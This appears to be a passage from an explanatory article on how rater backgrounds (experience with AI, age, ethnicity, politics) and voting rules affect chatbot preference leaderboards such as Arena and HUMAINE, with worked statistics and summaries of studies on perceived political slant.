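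Later newcomers also arrived with higher standards. The chance that a new address's first recorded vote was "both are bad" rose by 1.25 percentage points per month. These people may already have used better chatbots elsewhere, or they may have been more critical from the start. Turnover could therefore have contributed to the trend, but it doesn't easily explain the change within the same addresses.

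The rise also appeared in 17 of the 18 models with enough votes, making them seem to be getting worse. For each model, Chen and colleagues used battles between other models to estimate how harshly people voted each month. Subtracting this estimate cut the average monthly rise from 1.40 points to 0.19. If the rise had come from separate faults in each model, the subtraction would not have removed most of it.

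### Experience with AI as a rater background

The most natural explanation is that people judge answers against those they have seen before. Psychologists call this standard an adaptation level. As chatbots improve, the standard rises, and an answer that impressed people in 2023 disappoints them in 2024. By the researchers' estimate, an average model on Arena in August 2024 would have scored 78% against an average one from May 2023. Yet "both are bad" made up 19.4% of all votes at the start and 20.6% at the end, suggesting that voters' standards rose about as fast as the models improved.

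The votes of experienced Arena users fit this explanation. Within the same month, people who had already voted at least ten times were 2.56 points more likely to reject both answers than those who had voted less. Meeting a strong model in one battle did not make voters harsher in the next, so their standards seem to rise slowly. But the log does not record which chatbots people used elsewhere. The average model also improved almost in a straight line over time, so Chen and colleagues could not separate the effect of better AI from that of anything else that grew over the same months. Nor could they tell whether people demanded more or noticed more mistakes.

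The results suggest that experience with AI is part of a rater's background. Two voters of the same age, politics and education may judge answers differently because one has used chatbots daily for two years and the other has just started. Here, experience affected whether raters thought an answer was good enough, but not which of two answers they preferred. This may be because raters can compare two visible answers without relying on a remembered standard, so their choice stayed the same as their standards rose.

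An arena that ranks models by comparisons has some protection from this kind of change, but rising standards can still affect its scores. Suppose a chatbot wins two-thirds of decisive votes against a rival, and the arena counts every other vote as half a win for each. If 64% of votes are decisive, the chatbot's win rate is 61%, a lead of about 75 points. If stricter voters reduce the decisive share to 50%, the chatbot still ranks higher, but its win rate falls to 58% and its lead to about 58 points.

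The steady overall result could also hide changes that cancel out, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. Some pairs may have moved towards the stronger model and others away from it. Groups of voters may also have shifted in opposite directions, but we cannot check this without a record of voters' backgrounds.

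## When does a difference between raters bias a ranking?

People who call a chatbot ranking biased may mean that the voters were unrepresentative, that they made factual mistakes, or that they wanted different things. The first two are errors, but real differences in taste or values are not, because the vote is meant to record them.

### Sampling bias, mistakes and taste

Sampling bias is the difference between the ranking that the voters produce and the one that the target population would produce. The target population is the people whose preferences the ranking should represent. Arena's ranking might be accurate for programmers and wrong for pensioners, so whether it has sampling bias depends on the target population. Angelopoulos's description of voting as a way to "represent people" doesn't specify which people. *compar:IA*, written by the team behind the French government's arena, calls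 the arena's leaderboard positions indicative because they depend on who uses the site, who chooses to take part and what they ask.

Whether a panel of raters is good enough can depend on whom it is choosing for, as an experiment in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* shows. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people from 75 countries chat with 21 language models and rate the answers. They then drew many random panels of 100 from the US participants, took the model each panel rated highest, and measured how much other participants liked that model. All-white panels seemed to choose slightly better than representative ones for the US sample as a whole, but the models they chose suited non-white participants less well.

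Factual mistakes are a separate problem, which a representative sample does not solve because everyone in a country could make the same mistake. Suppose two replies give different deadlines for a tax return, and a voter prefers the one with the wrong date because it is better written. One way to recognise such a mistake is to ask whether the voter would switch after learning the correct date.

Preference heterogeneity means real differences in which answers people prefer, which can remain even after every factual error is corrected. Two voters who ask about rent control might agree on how it affects rents and construction, but one cares more about current tenants and the other about people still looking for a home. Many votes probably reflect both preferences and factual errors, since people often hold mistaken beliefs about the subjects on which their values differ.

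A minority can be badly served even when the raters are a representative sample. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a company that trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' votes. Most customers come from richer families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. The sample is biased if the target population is everyone applying to college, but accurate if it is the company's own customers. Even in the second case, the poorer students get less helpful answers because the majority outvotes them.

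### How the mix of voters changes the result

Suppose that group 1 prefers chatbot A to chatbot B in 60% of battles, and group 2 prefers it in 40%. A's overall win rate is the average of the two, weighted by each group's share of the votes:

A's win rate = (group 1's share × 60%) + (group 2's share × 40%)

If group 1 casts 80% of the votes, the overall win rate is 48% + 8% = 56%, which is a lead of about 42 points on Arena's scale.

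| Group 1's share of votes | A's win rate | A's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 56% | 42 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 40% | 48% | −14 |

Nobody changes their mind between the rows of this table. If group 1 makes up 40% of the target population but casts 80% of the votes, the arena puts A 42 points ahead when it should be 14 points behind. The error in the win rate is

(group 1's share of votes − its share of the population) × (difference between the groups' win rates)

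which here is 40% × 20%, or 8 percentage points.

Because this is a product, sampling bias occurs only if the groups differ in preference and their shares of the votes differ from their shares of the target population. An arena where young men cast 90% of the votes would still give the right ranking for the whole country if young men had the same preferences as everyone else. Two groups could disagree completely without biasing the ranking if each group's share of the votes matched its share of the population.

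Small differences between raters can matter at the top of a leaderboard. If a model's win rate differs by 10 percentage points between two groups, and one group's share of the votes is 10 points too high, the model's overall win rate is off by one percentage point. Near an even split, that equals about 7 arena points, the same as Gemini 4 Carbon's lead over Gemini 4 Argon in November 2026.

The calculation also works for more than two chatbots. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that when voters disagree and every pair is compared equally often, the Bradley-Terry model ranks the options by their average win rate against the others. The Borda count, an old voting rule, gives the same order. Each chatbot's average win rate is again a weighted average of the groups' win rates, so the same two conditions apply.

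### Does any single ranking of divided voters mislead?

Some researchers think better sampling wouldn't solve the problem, because divided voters have no common order to discover. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with six chatbots, A to F, and two imaginary electorates. In the first, 60% of people rank the chatbots from A to F and the other 40% rank them from F to A. In the second, people have ten different rankings, but everyone's favourite is A, B or C. Both electorates produce identical results for every pair, so the Bradley-Terry model ranks the chatbots from A to F in both. The top three include everyone's favourite in the second electorate, but in the first they are the three chatbots that 40% of people like least.

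The researchers propose a test for this kind of exclusion. A top three fails if more than a third of people prefer the same outside chatbot to all three members, a top four fails if more than a quarter do, and so on. They applied the test to simulated voters based on Arena data. Each voter's ranking was a random variation on the ranking for one of the 20 largest prompt categories. When voters stayed close to their category's ranking, the Bradley-Terry top four and top five failed. When voters varied a lot, every list passed, because no large group preferred the same outside chatbot to everything on the list. The simulation shows that exclusion is possible, but it used categories of prompts in place of groups of people.

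The ranking in the six-chatbot example is still correct in one sense, because A would beat F by 60 votes to 40. It misleads only if a reader takes it to show what each person would like. That mistake is easy to make because many people consult a leaderboard to choose a chatbot for themselves.

Another objection is that even a perfectly representative sample of voters does not determine which chatbot should come first. According to *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the Bradley-Terry model can fail to rank first a chatbot that beats every rival. Suppose 51% of voters like A best and 49% like it least, while 90% prefer B to C. A beats both B and C, but only by 51 to 49. B's average win rate is 69.5%, so it ranks first. Some people would call A the rightful winner, and others would prefer B because fewer voters rank it last. More representative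 voters would not settle this disagreement, because it is about voting rules.

Votes also don't record how strongly people prefer one chatbot to another. If 60% of people find A slightly better and 40% find it much worse, A wins the vote even though B may satisfy people more on average. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) distinguishes the ranking by votes from the ranking by average satisfaction, and explains why one vote per person cannot generally recover the second. Repeated votes by the same person on the same kind of task can help, because someone with a strong preference should choose the same chatbot more consistently.

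*Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka et al., 2026) tries to show the problem in real votes. It found that 72% of about 89,000 decisive Arena votes cancelled out, meaning that each had an opposite vote on the same pair of chatbots. But close contests produce this result even when voters have identical tastes. If every voter has a 64% chance of choosing the stronger chatbot, 36 of every 100 votes go to the weaker one and cancel 36 of the others, so 72% cancel out. The paper also puts the leader's chance of beating the fiftieth-ranked chatbot at 53%, based on a 50-point gap, but on Arena's scale a 50-point gap means a 57% chance.

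Their better evidence is that separate rankings for each language predicted votes in that language more accurately than the overall ranking did. However, they tested each ranking on the same votes they had used to fit it, and some groups had as few as 50 votes for 52 chatbots. Many chatbots in such a group appear only once or twice, so the ranking can match their results by giving them extreme scores. This exaggerates how much the voters within each language agree.

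Divided voters can still have a clear overall favourite. Khalaf and colleagues used a method that does not assume a single order and can return several winners, but on the pooled Arena votes it returned only Gemini 2.5 Pro. When they split the votes into four language groups and sought the best result for the worst-served group, they got a mixture of four chatbots. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) also reports differences between groups among 23,404 participants in the US and UK. With the groups weighted to match the census, Gemini 2.5 Pro still had a 95.6% probability of being the best of 28 models overall.

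An overall favourite may still not be most people's first choice. In Kirk and colleagues' US sample, the most popular model was the top choice of only 45% of participants who saw it alongside up to three others. A single ranking can therefore be a good guide to which chatbot would win the most votes in a particular population but a poor guide to which one a particular person should use.

### Different questions or different judgements

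Groups of raters can rank chatbots differently for two reasons. First, people from different backgrounds ask different things, and chatbots have different strengths. Second, people disagree about the same answers.

Differences in the prompts raters write can reverse a ranking even if the raters would vote the same way on any given pair of answers. Suppose chatbot A beats chatbot B in 70% of battles about code and 40% of battles about travel, whichever group is voting. Programmers ask about code 80% of the time and travel otherwise, so A wins 64% of their battles. Retirees ask about code only 20% of the time, so A wins 46% of theirs. The two groups therefore rank the chatbots in opposite orders. Separate rankings for code and travel would remove this difference, but not one caused by differences in judgement.

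Kirk and colleagues found signs of both routes. They sorted participants' opening prompts into 22 topics and tested whether gender, age, ethnicity, religion and region of birth predicted the choice of topic. About 11% of these relationships were statistically significant, compared with about 1% expected by chance. For example, older people asked more about elections and travel than younger people did. The topic also affected the ranking. Zephyr-7B did well in conversations about controversial subjects but not when participants could ask about anything, and Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern.

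Some participants asked nearly the same question, which let the researchers look for differences in judgement. For example, seven religious and seven non-religious people asked whether God exists. People who asked the same thing still had different preferences, but each opening prompt went to at most four of the 21 models, so they could have been judging different answers.

To isolate judgement, researchers have to hold the answers fixed too. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, did this with 15,000 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. They wrote 60 everyday prompts and prepared four answers to each, most of them chosen to express different values. Each participant picked a favourite answer to 20 of the prompts. People within each country disagreed widely, and this cannot be because they asked different questions. Comparisons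 between countries are slightly less controlled, because participants read the answers in translation.

| What raters judge | Example | What a difference between groups could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to their own prompts | Arena; Petrova and colleagues | Different questions, different judgements or both |
| Different answers to the same prompt | Part of the data from Kirk and colleagues | Different judgements or different answers |
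| The same answers to the same prompt | Zhang and colleagues | Different judgements |

Holding the answers fixed may produce a result that doesn't reflect what happens on an arena. When Zhang and colleagues gave the same prompts to 21 language models, the English answers nearly all leaned towards secular values and individual self-expression. A religious voter and a secular voter comparing two typical chatbots may therefore find nothing to disagree about. Their differences in values would then have little effect on the ranking until someone released a chatbot that answered differently.

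A crossed design could measure both routes. Researchers would collect prompts from each group and have both groups judge the same answers to all of them. In the example above, programmers and retirees would both prefer A 64% of the time on the programmers' prompts and 46% of the time on the retirees' prompts, which would show that only their prompts differ. If the groups voted differently on the same prompts, that would show that their judgements differ too.

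### How small groups differ by chance

Two groups with identical preferences will almost never produce identical rankings, because each casts a limited number of votes. The standard error measures the typical size of this chance variation. For a win rate *p* and *n* independent votes, it is

√(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*)

With 400 votes on an evenly matched pair, this is √(0.25/400), or 2.5 percentage points, which is about 17 arena points.

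The difference between two such groups is even noisier, because both results vary. Its standard error is about 3.5 percentage points, so in one case out of twenty the groups' win rates will differ by more than about 7 percentage points by chance. That corresponds to around 48 arena points, nearly twice the gap between first and tenth place on the November 2026 leaderboard.

This example is optimistic because all 400 votes go to one pair of chatbots. If a group's 400 votes cover 20 chatbots equally, each chatbot appears in only 40 battles, and the standard error of its average win rate is about 8 percentage points. Votes by the same person also tend to be similar, so 400 votes from 40 people give less information about a group than 400 votes from 400 people. Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 participants at random from their whole sample and found too much noise to identify a clear favourite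 among the top ten models.

Researchers can test whether a group's ranking is distinctive by comparing the group with random groups of the same size. For 300 conservative raters, they first measure how far the group's ranking is from the overall ranking. They then draw 300 raters at random from the whole sample and measure the same distance. They repeat this a thousand times to see how far the ranking of a group that size usually strays by chance. If the conservatives' ranking is further away than 95% of the random ones, chance is an unlikely explanation.

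Each random group should be made up of whole raters with all their votes, to preserve the similarity between one person's votes. It should also have the same number of votes as the real group. Moondra and colleagues included random groups, and their scores were much less spread out than the language groups' scores. But they do not report matching the group sizes, and they could not keep each person's votes together because they had no voter identities.

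Passing the test rules out chance, but the difference may still come from the prompts, since conservatives may have asked different questions. The test can also miss a large difference when a group is small, so failing it does not show that the groups agree. Researchers who test many groups need a stricter threshold, or one in twenty will pass by luck. To guard against noise, Petrova and colleagues also used a statistical model that pulls each group's scores towards the overall scores unless the group's own votes are good evidence for separating them.

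*Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily the effect of group size can be mistaken for a difference between groups. In the study, 3,234 people in the UK compared excerpts from political debates and chose the more persuasive speaker. The researchers ranked 22 debaters, 13 human and nine AI, and then made separate rankings for groups of raters. Each group's ranking put some of the 231 possible pairs of debaters in a different order from the overall ranking.

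| Group | Judgements | Pairs in a different order |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 5,580 | 6 |
| Left-leaning | 4,773 | 7 |
| Right-leaning | 1,341 | 25 |
| Aged 61–70 | 795 | 24 |
| Over 70 | 174 | 51 |

The smaller groups of raters are generally further from the overall ranking, as we would expect by chance, so their distances don't show that older and right-leaning people judge persuasion differently. The right-leaning group and the group in their sixties are fairly similar in size, and they are almost equally far from the overall ranking. Women cast more than half of all the judgements, so the overall ranking is bound to resemble theirs.

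Robinson and colleagues warn that the differences may partly reflect sample size, and they present the patterns as hypotheses for larger and more balanced studies. They did not check whether random groups of raters would differ as much, but other researchers can, because they released the judgements with the raters' demographic details.

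## How far do rankings move between age, ethnic and political groups?

The most detailed evidence comes from HUMAINE, a panel study in which people in the US and UK compared 28 chatbots. Rankings differed more between age groups than between ethnic or political ones. Petrova and colleagues ran the study for Prolific, a company that recruits research participants. The study's groups of raters are all of similar size, which makes their rankings easier to compare than those in the study of political debates.

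### How HUMAINE collects its votes

The researchers recruited people from 22 groups, ten in the US and twelve in the UK. Each country had three age groups and four ethnic groups, and the US had three political groups while the UK had five. A person can belong to several groups, so a Hispanic Democrat aged 25 counts in the results for Hispanic people, Democrats and young adults. Each group contributed between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons.

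Participants earned £9 an hour and chose their own topics. Two anonymous chatbots answered each message side by side. Participants could vote only after three turns, and the median conversation had six turns, whereas Arena's early conversations averaged 1.3. The researchers used a language model to detect lazy or repetitive messages and removed anyone who received three warnings (less than 1.6% of the sample). The task took about 15 minutes, so these votes probably reflect more thought than a typical vote on Arena.

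Each participant then judged which chatbot was better at the task, at communicating, at adapting to the conversation, and at being trustworthy and safe, and which was better overall. They could choose a tie on any of the five questions. The first four questions came from a pilot study in which 514 Americans rated chatbots on 30 qualities, many of which turned out to overlap.

Petrova and colleagues report 23,404 participants and 119,890 answers, or about 24,000 comparisons with five answers each. The number of different people may be lower, because participants could repeat the task for each group they belonged to. For an earlier version of the data, Prolific's *HUMAINE* (2025) reports 21,352 completed comparisons, while an abstract by Petrova and colleagues reports 21,352 participants. If some people voted several times, the results are a little less certain than they would be with 23,404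 different people.

### A common strength plus adjustments for each group

Arena's Bradley-Terry model gives each chatbot one strength for everybody. The HUMAINE model also starts with a common strength, then adds three adjustments that depend on the rater's age, ethnicity and politics. For a particular rater, chatbot A's advantage over chatbot B is

*d* = (A's strength − B's strength) + (A's adjustments − B's adjustments) / √3

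where "adjustments" means the sum of the three. Dividing by √3 keeps their combined effect on the same scale as one adjustment. If the researchers don't know a rater's politics, the political adjustment is zero.

The model also allows for ties, which have their own parameter, *t*:

P(A wins) = e^*d* / Z

P(tie) = *t* / Z

P(B wins) = e^(−*d*) / Z

Z is the sum of the three numerators, so the probabilities add up to one. Suppose *t* is 0.22, which makes two equally strong chatbots tie about 10% of the time, and A's common strength is 0.10 higher than B's. Without adjustments, A would win 49.6% of comparisons and lose 40.6%. If young raters' adjustments favour A by a total of 0.12, A would win 52.7% of their comparisons and lose 37.5%.

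The model uses partial pooling to guard against noise, which pulls weakly supported adjustments towards zero. For each question, the age adjustments share one setting that controls their typical size, the ethnic adjustments share another, and the political adjustments share a third. The model estimates a larger age setting if age groups differ consistently across many chatbots, and a smaller one if they don't.

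The researchers also built in a starting assumption that the adjustments would be small. By my conversion to Arena's scale, this assumption puts a typical adjustment at about 15 points, although enough votes can override it.

Finally, the researchers reweighted the groups to match the population, a method called post-stratification. They multiplied each group's adjustment by the group's share of the population and added the results to the chatbot's common strength. Petrova and colleagues say the shares come from census data, but neither country's census asks about party support, so the political shares must have another source.

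The model adds the three adjustments together, which assumes that being over 55 has the same effect on a Labour supporter as on a Conservative. The researchers checked this assumption for tie rates, but not for which chatbot people preferred. In the US, combinations of age and politics explained 7% of the variation in tie rates, while combinations involving ethnicity explained about 41%. In the UK, the combinations explained between 29% and 50%.

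The differences behind these percentages are small. In the US, every combination's tie rate was within 2 percentage points of the rate that the additive assumption predicts. The smallest US combinations had about 170 comparisons, so a tie rate near 10% has a standard error of 2.3 points. In the UK, the largest deviation was 8.5 points, but one combination, Black supporters of Reform UK, had only 26 comparisons and a standard error of about 6 points. Much of this variation could therefore be chance.

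### Age made the largest difference

Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first overall and a version of DeepSeek-V3 second. Magistral Medium, from Mistral, followed in a close group with Grok 4 and Grok 3. To measure disagreement, the researchers counted how many places above or below its overall rank each chatbot placed in a group's ranking.

| Background | Groups | Average shift in places |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 18–34, 35–54, 55 and over | 2.8 |
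| Politics | US: Democrat, Republican, Independent; UK: Conservative, Labour, Liberal Democrat, Green, Reform UK | 1.5 |
| Ethnicity | US: White, African American, Hispanic, Asian; UK: White, Black, Asian, other | 1.3 |

The age difference is clearest for Magistral Medium, which ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the UK, it ranked second among the younger group and tenth among the older group. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better among older people, ranking first with them in both countries.

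Whether rankings differ more between political groups or ethnic groups is less certain. In its first release of the results, Prolific described disagreement as high between age groups, moderate between ethnic groups and low between political groups. In the later paper, political groups differ slightly more than ethnic groups. Prolific also concluded in the first release that the differences were too small to change the top of the ranking fundamentally.

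Ethnicity may matter more for other kinds of judgement. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) found that raters' ethnic background was a systematic source of disagreement about toxic language and hate speech, while the effect of age varied between datasets. Raters have less reason to divide along ethnic lines when chatting about recipes or sport than when judging whether a comment is racist.

Newer chatbots have overtaken those in the study, which date from 2025 or earlier. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, using data to June 2026, ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro fifth, behind three newer Google models and Claude Fable 5. Magistral Medium's fall from first to fifth is no longer much use for choosing a chatbot, but it is still evidence that young and old raters can disagree.

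### What is a place worth?

A shift of 2.8 places could reflect a large or tiny difference in preferences, depending on how closely matched the chatbots are. Petrova and colleagues report the shifts only in places, but a later update, *GPT-5.6 joins the HUMAINE leaderboard* (Bhatia, 2026), gives some win rates that help to interpret them. These show how OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, Terra, Luna and Sol, did against each other and against the company's older GPT-5.2 Chat on a board of 54 chatbots.

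| Pair, with places | Places apart | Win rate of the higher-ranked chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Chat (11th) and Terra (27th) | 16 | 57% |
| GPT-5.2 Chat (11th) and Luna (36th) | 25 | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 Chat (11th) and Sol (38th) | 27 | 67% |
| Terra (27th) and Luna (36th) | 9 | 57% |
| Terra (27th) and Sol (38th) | 11 | 61% |

In these pairs, one place corresponds to between 0.4 and 1 percentage point of win rate. The original board had about half as many chatbots, so each place there probably corresponded to about twice as much. On that basis, the average shift is roughly 2 to 5 percentage points between age groups, and roughly 1 to 3 between political groups and between ethnic groups. These estimates are rough because a chatbot's place also depends on how its neighbours move.

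An individual user would find it hard to notice differences of this size, but they can change the order of the top chatbots in an arena. If people over 55 made up 35% of the target population but cast only 10% of the votes, a 5-point difference between them and younger people would shift a chatbot's score by about 9 arena points, enough to swap the top two chatbots of November 2026.

### Could the shifts be due to chance?

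Some of the movement in rankings between groups is almost certainly sampling noise. Each chatbot appeared in only about 130 to 190 of a group's comparisons, so the standard error of its win rate within that group is around 4 percentage points, which alone could move it by several places. Partial pooling removes some of this noise, but Petrova and colleagues do not compare the shifts with those between random groups of raters. They released the votes with the raters' backgrounds, so other researchers could make this comparison.

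Comparing age, politics and ethnicity gives more convincing evidence than any single figure. The groups are similar in size, so chance should affect all three comparisons about equally, yet rankings shift roughly twice as much between age groups as between political or ethnic groups. Magistral Medium also ranked lower among older participants in both countries, which had different participants.

Partial pooling could exaggerate this contrast. If the data show real age differences for a few chatbots, the model shrinks all the age adjustments less, including those that are mostly noise. It shrinks all the ethnic adjustments more when there is little evidence of ethnic differences, even if some of them are real. Age plausibly matters most, but the shifts of 1.3 and 1.5 places are weak evidence for or against effects of ethnicity and politics.

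An independent reanalysis by Khalaf and colleagues found that ethnic and political groups often disagreed about which chatbot in a pair was better. But the smallest ethnic group cast 1,392 votes across 105 pairs, or about 13 per pair, so chance would produce many such disagreements.

### When raters cannot choose

Participants called a tie in 10% of comparisons on the overall question but in 65% on trust, ethics and safety. The chatbots may have been about equally safe, or the conversations may have given people little to judge, since someone who asks for a recipe, for example, learns almost nothing about a chatbot's ethics.

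Because 65% of votes on trust are ties, a chatbot that wins two-thirds of the decisive votes has a win rate of only 56%, which makes trust rankings especially sensitive to noise. This may partly explain why Magistral Medium ranks twelfth on trust but second on adapting to the conversation.

Older participants called more ties. On the overall question, the tie rate rose from 9.7% among people aged 18 to 34 to 12.5% among those aged 55 and over. This increase is about four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The rise was larger for task performance, from 32% to 39%. For communication style, the tie rate was between 17% and 20% in every age group.

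Petrova and colleagues suggest that younger people have clearer expectations of what a chatbot should be able to do. Or older people may have asked questions that both chatbots could answer well. Bhatia explains ties in general in a similar way, saying that when both chatbots can plan a trip competently, the quality of the plan no longer separates them.

The five answers are also not fully independent. Prolific later found that one general preference accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in them. Many participants seem to have decided which chatbot they liked and then favoured it on the other questions.

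### Is age the cause?

Participants in HUMAINE chose their own topics, so the study cannot separate differences in how groups judged answers from differences in what they asked. About 13% of conversations concerned health, 9% sport and 8% technology, and these shares may well vary with age. Prolific listed the interaction between topics and demographic groups as future work.

Age may also stand in for other differences, because the model has no terms for education, gender, income or experience with AI. Experience made Arena's voters harder to please. If older participants have used chatbots less, some of the apparent effect of age may be an effect of experience, which could fade as they use chatbots more.

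Reweighting to the census cannot make participants typical of their age groups in every way. A 65-year-old who does paid tasks online is probably more comfortable with computers than most people that age. The group aged 55 and over also combines people who are still working with people in their eighties, which may hide differences between them.

The results may not carry over to Arena either, because its visitors ask different questions. Technical assistance made up 2.4% of HUMAINE conversations, far less than the share of Arena votes that involve coding. Young and old programmers might agree about which code works even if they prefer different styles of conversation.

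Prolific has a commercial interest in the result. It sells access to participants with known backgrounds, tells AI developers that "your preference data reflects whoever was easiest to recruit," and advertises HUMAINE's method as the one it uses in evaluations for clients. Independent replications would therefore be useful, although Petrova and colleagues published the study at a major machine-learning conference, and others can check it using the released votes.

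### Weak for individuals, visible in groups

Prolific's later work makes demographic groups look less important. By June 2026, HUMAINE covered 51 chatbots and 50,769 decisive votes. Prolific reports that age, country, education and ethnicity together explain only about 1% of how people judge, and that information about the rater hardly helped predict which answer they would choose.

The 1% figure does not measure which chatbots people prefer. The results behind it include how much participants wrote in optional comments and their style of judgement, such as whether they favoured one chatbot on every question or made a trade-off between them. The association between these styles and demographic groups was about 0.05 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect).

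Even an association this weak could affect a ranking if it applied to people's choice of chatbot. Suppose half the raters are young and half are old, and a chatbot wins 52.5% of comparisons among the young and 47.5% among the old. The association between age and choice is then exactly 0.05. Knowing a rater's age would barely help predict their vote, but the chatbot's scores in the two groups would differ by about 35 arena points. Prolific gives the same explanation for why some chatbots rank three or four places higher in one country than in the other, even though knowing a person's country does little to predict their vote.

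Later results for particular groups are less certain, because each new chatbot starts with few votes. Bhatia reports early signs that Americans aged 18 to 34 prefer GPT-5.6 Terra to the older GPT-5.5, although GPT-5.5 ranks higher overall. Terra had about 1,100 comparisons at the time, and Bhatia warns that the error bars are wide. If those comparisons were divided equally among the six age groups in the two countries, each group would have about 180, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points.

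Prolific argues that a person's style of judgement matters much more than their demographic group. For the pairs of chatbots compared most often, the win rate varied by 25 to 40 percentage points between styles. But Prolific inferred each person's style from the same answers that recorded the winner, so the two could be related even if style had no influence on preference. It is now asking past participants about their personality, their attitudes to AI and how they make decisions, which would describe them independently of their votes.

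## Do political views change which answers people prefer?

On political questions, people tend to prefer answers that take their side, and conservatives' and liberals' approval ratings put the leading chatbots in slightly different orders. The effect on a general ranking is probably small, because in early data that came partly from Arena, only about one conversation in 25 concerned politics. In HUMAINE, political groups' rankings differed only modestly, but participants could talk about anything. Two other American studies asked people to judge answers on topics such as abortion, gun control and the death penalty.

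### Which answers look slanted?

The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall studied perceived slant, the political side that raters think an answer favours. In a 2025 experiment, they put 30 political questions to 24 language models from eight companies and showed 10,007 Americans pairs of answers without naming the models. According to Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*, participants chose the more biased answer, or said that both or neither were biased, and then gave the direction of the bias. They made 180,126 assessments, or 18 each.

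Raters from both parties mostly saw a slant to the left. On 18 of the 30 questions, they judged nearly all the models' answers to be left-leaning, according to Harrison's *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (2025). Republicans saw a slant in the models of all eight companies and Democrats in those of seven, and Republicans thought it was stronger. Raters saw the strongest slant in OpenAI's models, about four times that of Google's. Models from xAI, Elon Musk's company, came second, though xAI promotes them as unbiased.

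Raters saw a stronger slant towards the Democrats in OpenAI's o3 than in Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. On a scale where zero is neutral and negative scores indicate a slant towards the Democrats, o3 averaged −0.17 and Gemini −0.02, Fox Business reported. Raters thought o3 favoured the Democrats on 27 of the 30 topics and neither party on the other three. They thought Gemini favoured the Democrats on six topics, the Republicans on three and neither on 21.

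Hall's essay *AI's Political Architecture* describes a later round of the research, covering models released by late summer 2025, in which the order of the companies had changed. Raters now saw Grok, xAI's chatbot, as the most left-leaning of the major models, and saw no noticeable slant only in Gemini. Republicans again saw more slant than Democrats and independents did, but even Democrats saw a left-leaning slant in three of the five models. A rater's party therefore affects how slanted an answer seems, but does not fully determine which way it seems to lean.

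The researchers also asked the models to take a neutral stance. The new answers contained more words such as "balance" and "complex", and raters saw less slant in them. The drop in perceived slant was largest among Republicans, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*. Raters trusted the neutral answers more and were more willing to use the models that wrote them.

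### Why slant is different from preference and accuracy

Ratings of an answer's political slant don't show whether people like the answer. A Democrat might recognise that an answer opposing school vouchers favours their own side and still prefer it to a neutral one. Arena votes record which answer people prefer, but not whether politics influenced the choice. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall made a similar point to Fox Business about the "like" buttons in chatbots.

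The researchers therefore collected quality ratings too. In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall reports that Republicans rated Republican-slanted answers higher than other people did, and Democrats did the same for Democratic-slanted ones. But Republicans, Democrats and independents all gave their highest ratings to answers that seemed unslanted. This is encouraging for anyone trying to build a neutral chatbot, although the cause could run the other way, because people may be less inclined to call an answer slanted if they like it.

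Slant is also different from inaccuracy. Raters saw one answer about the death penalty, from a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba, as left-leaning. The answer favored abolition on the grounds that everyone deserves a second chance. It did not mention victims' families or deterrence, but leaving out one side's arguments does not make an answer inaccurate. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall mostly chose questions like this one, where people can agree on the facts and still disagree about which values matter most.

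A neutral answer can also be wrong. In February 2024, a user asked Gemini whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler had done more harm to society, and it replied that this was up to each person to decide. Hall uses this example to argue that chatbots should sometimes take a position. He told Harrison that the team planned to test questions with clear factual answers, because raters might see even a plain statement of fact as biased.

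Republicans see more left-leaning slant than Democrats do, so the average, like an arena ranking, also depends on who the raters are. A panel with too many Republicans would rate every model further to the left than a representative panel would. A score of zero means only that a particular group of people saw no slant on balance.

### Which chatbots does each side approve of?

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured approval directly in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*. They chose 20 divisive issues in US politics and collected ten prompts on each from Reddit, some neutral and others strongly for or against a policy. They generated eight answers to each of the 200 prompts, 1,600 in total. Five chatbots each gave an ordinary answer, and GPT-5.4 also wrote one answer arguing for the policy, one arguing against it and one presenting both sides.

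The researchers recruited 7,434 Americans and asked each for their position on four of the issues. The participants then read one answer on each issue, without knowing which model had written it, and rated how much they agreed with statements such as "I approve of this AI response". The researchers converted these ratings to a scale from 0 (strongly disagree) to 1 (strongly agree), where 0.5 is neutral and 0.75 means "agree". They released the ratings as a dataset called PARETO.

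The researchers divided people by their position on each issue, not by party as Westwood, Grimmer and Hall did. A Republican who favours higher taxes on the wealthy counts as liberal on that issue. This matters because most participants took a mix of liberal and conservative positions on their four issues.

| Answer | Approval on the conservative side | Approval on the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
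| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Llama Maverick | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.4, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4, presenting both sides | 0.68 | 0.69 |

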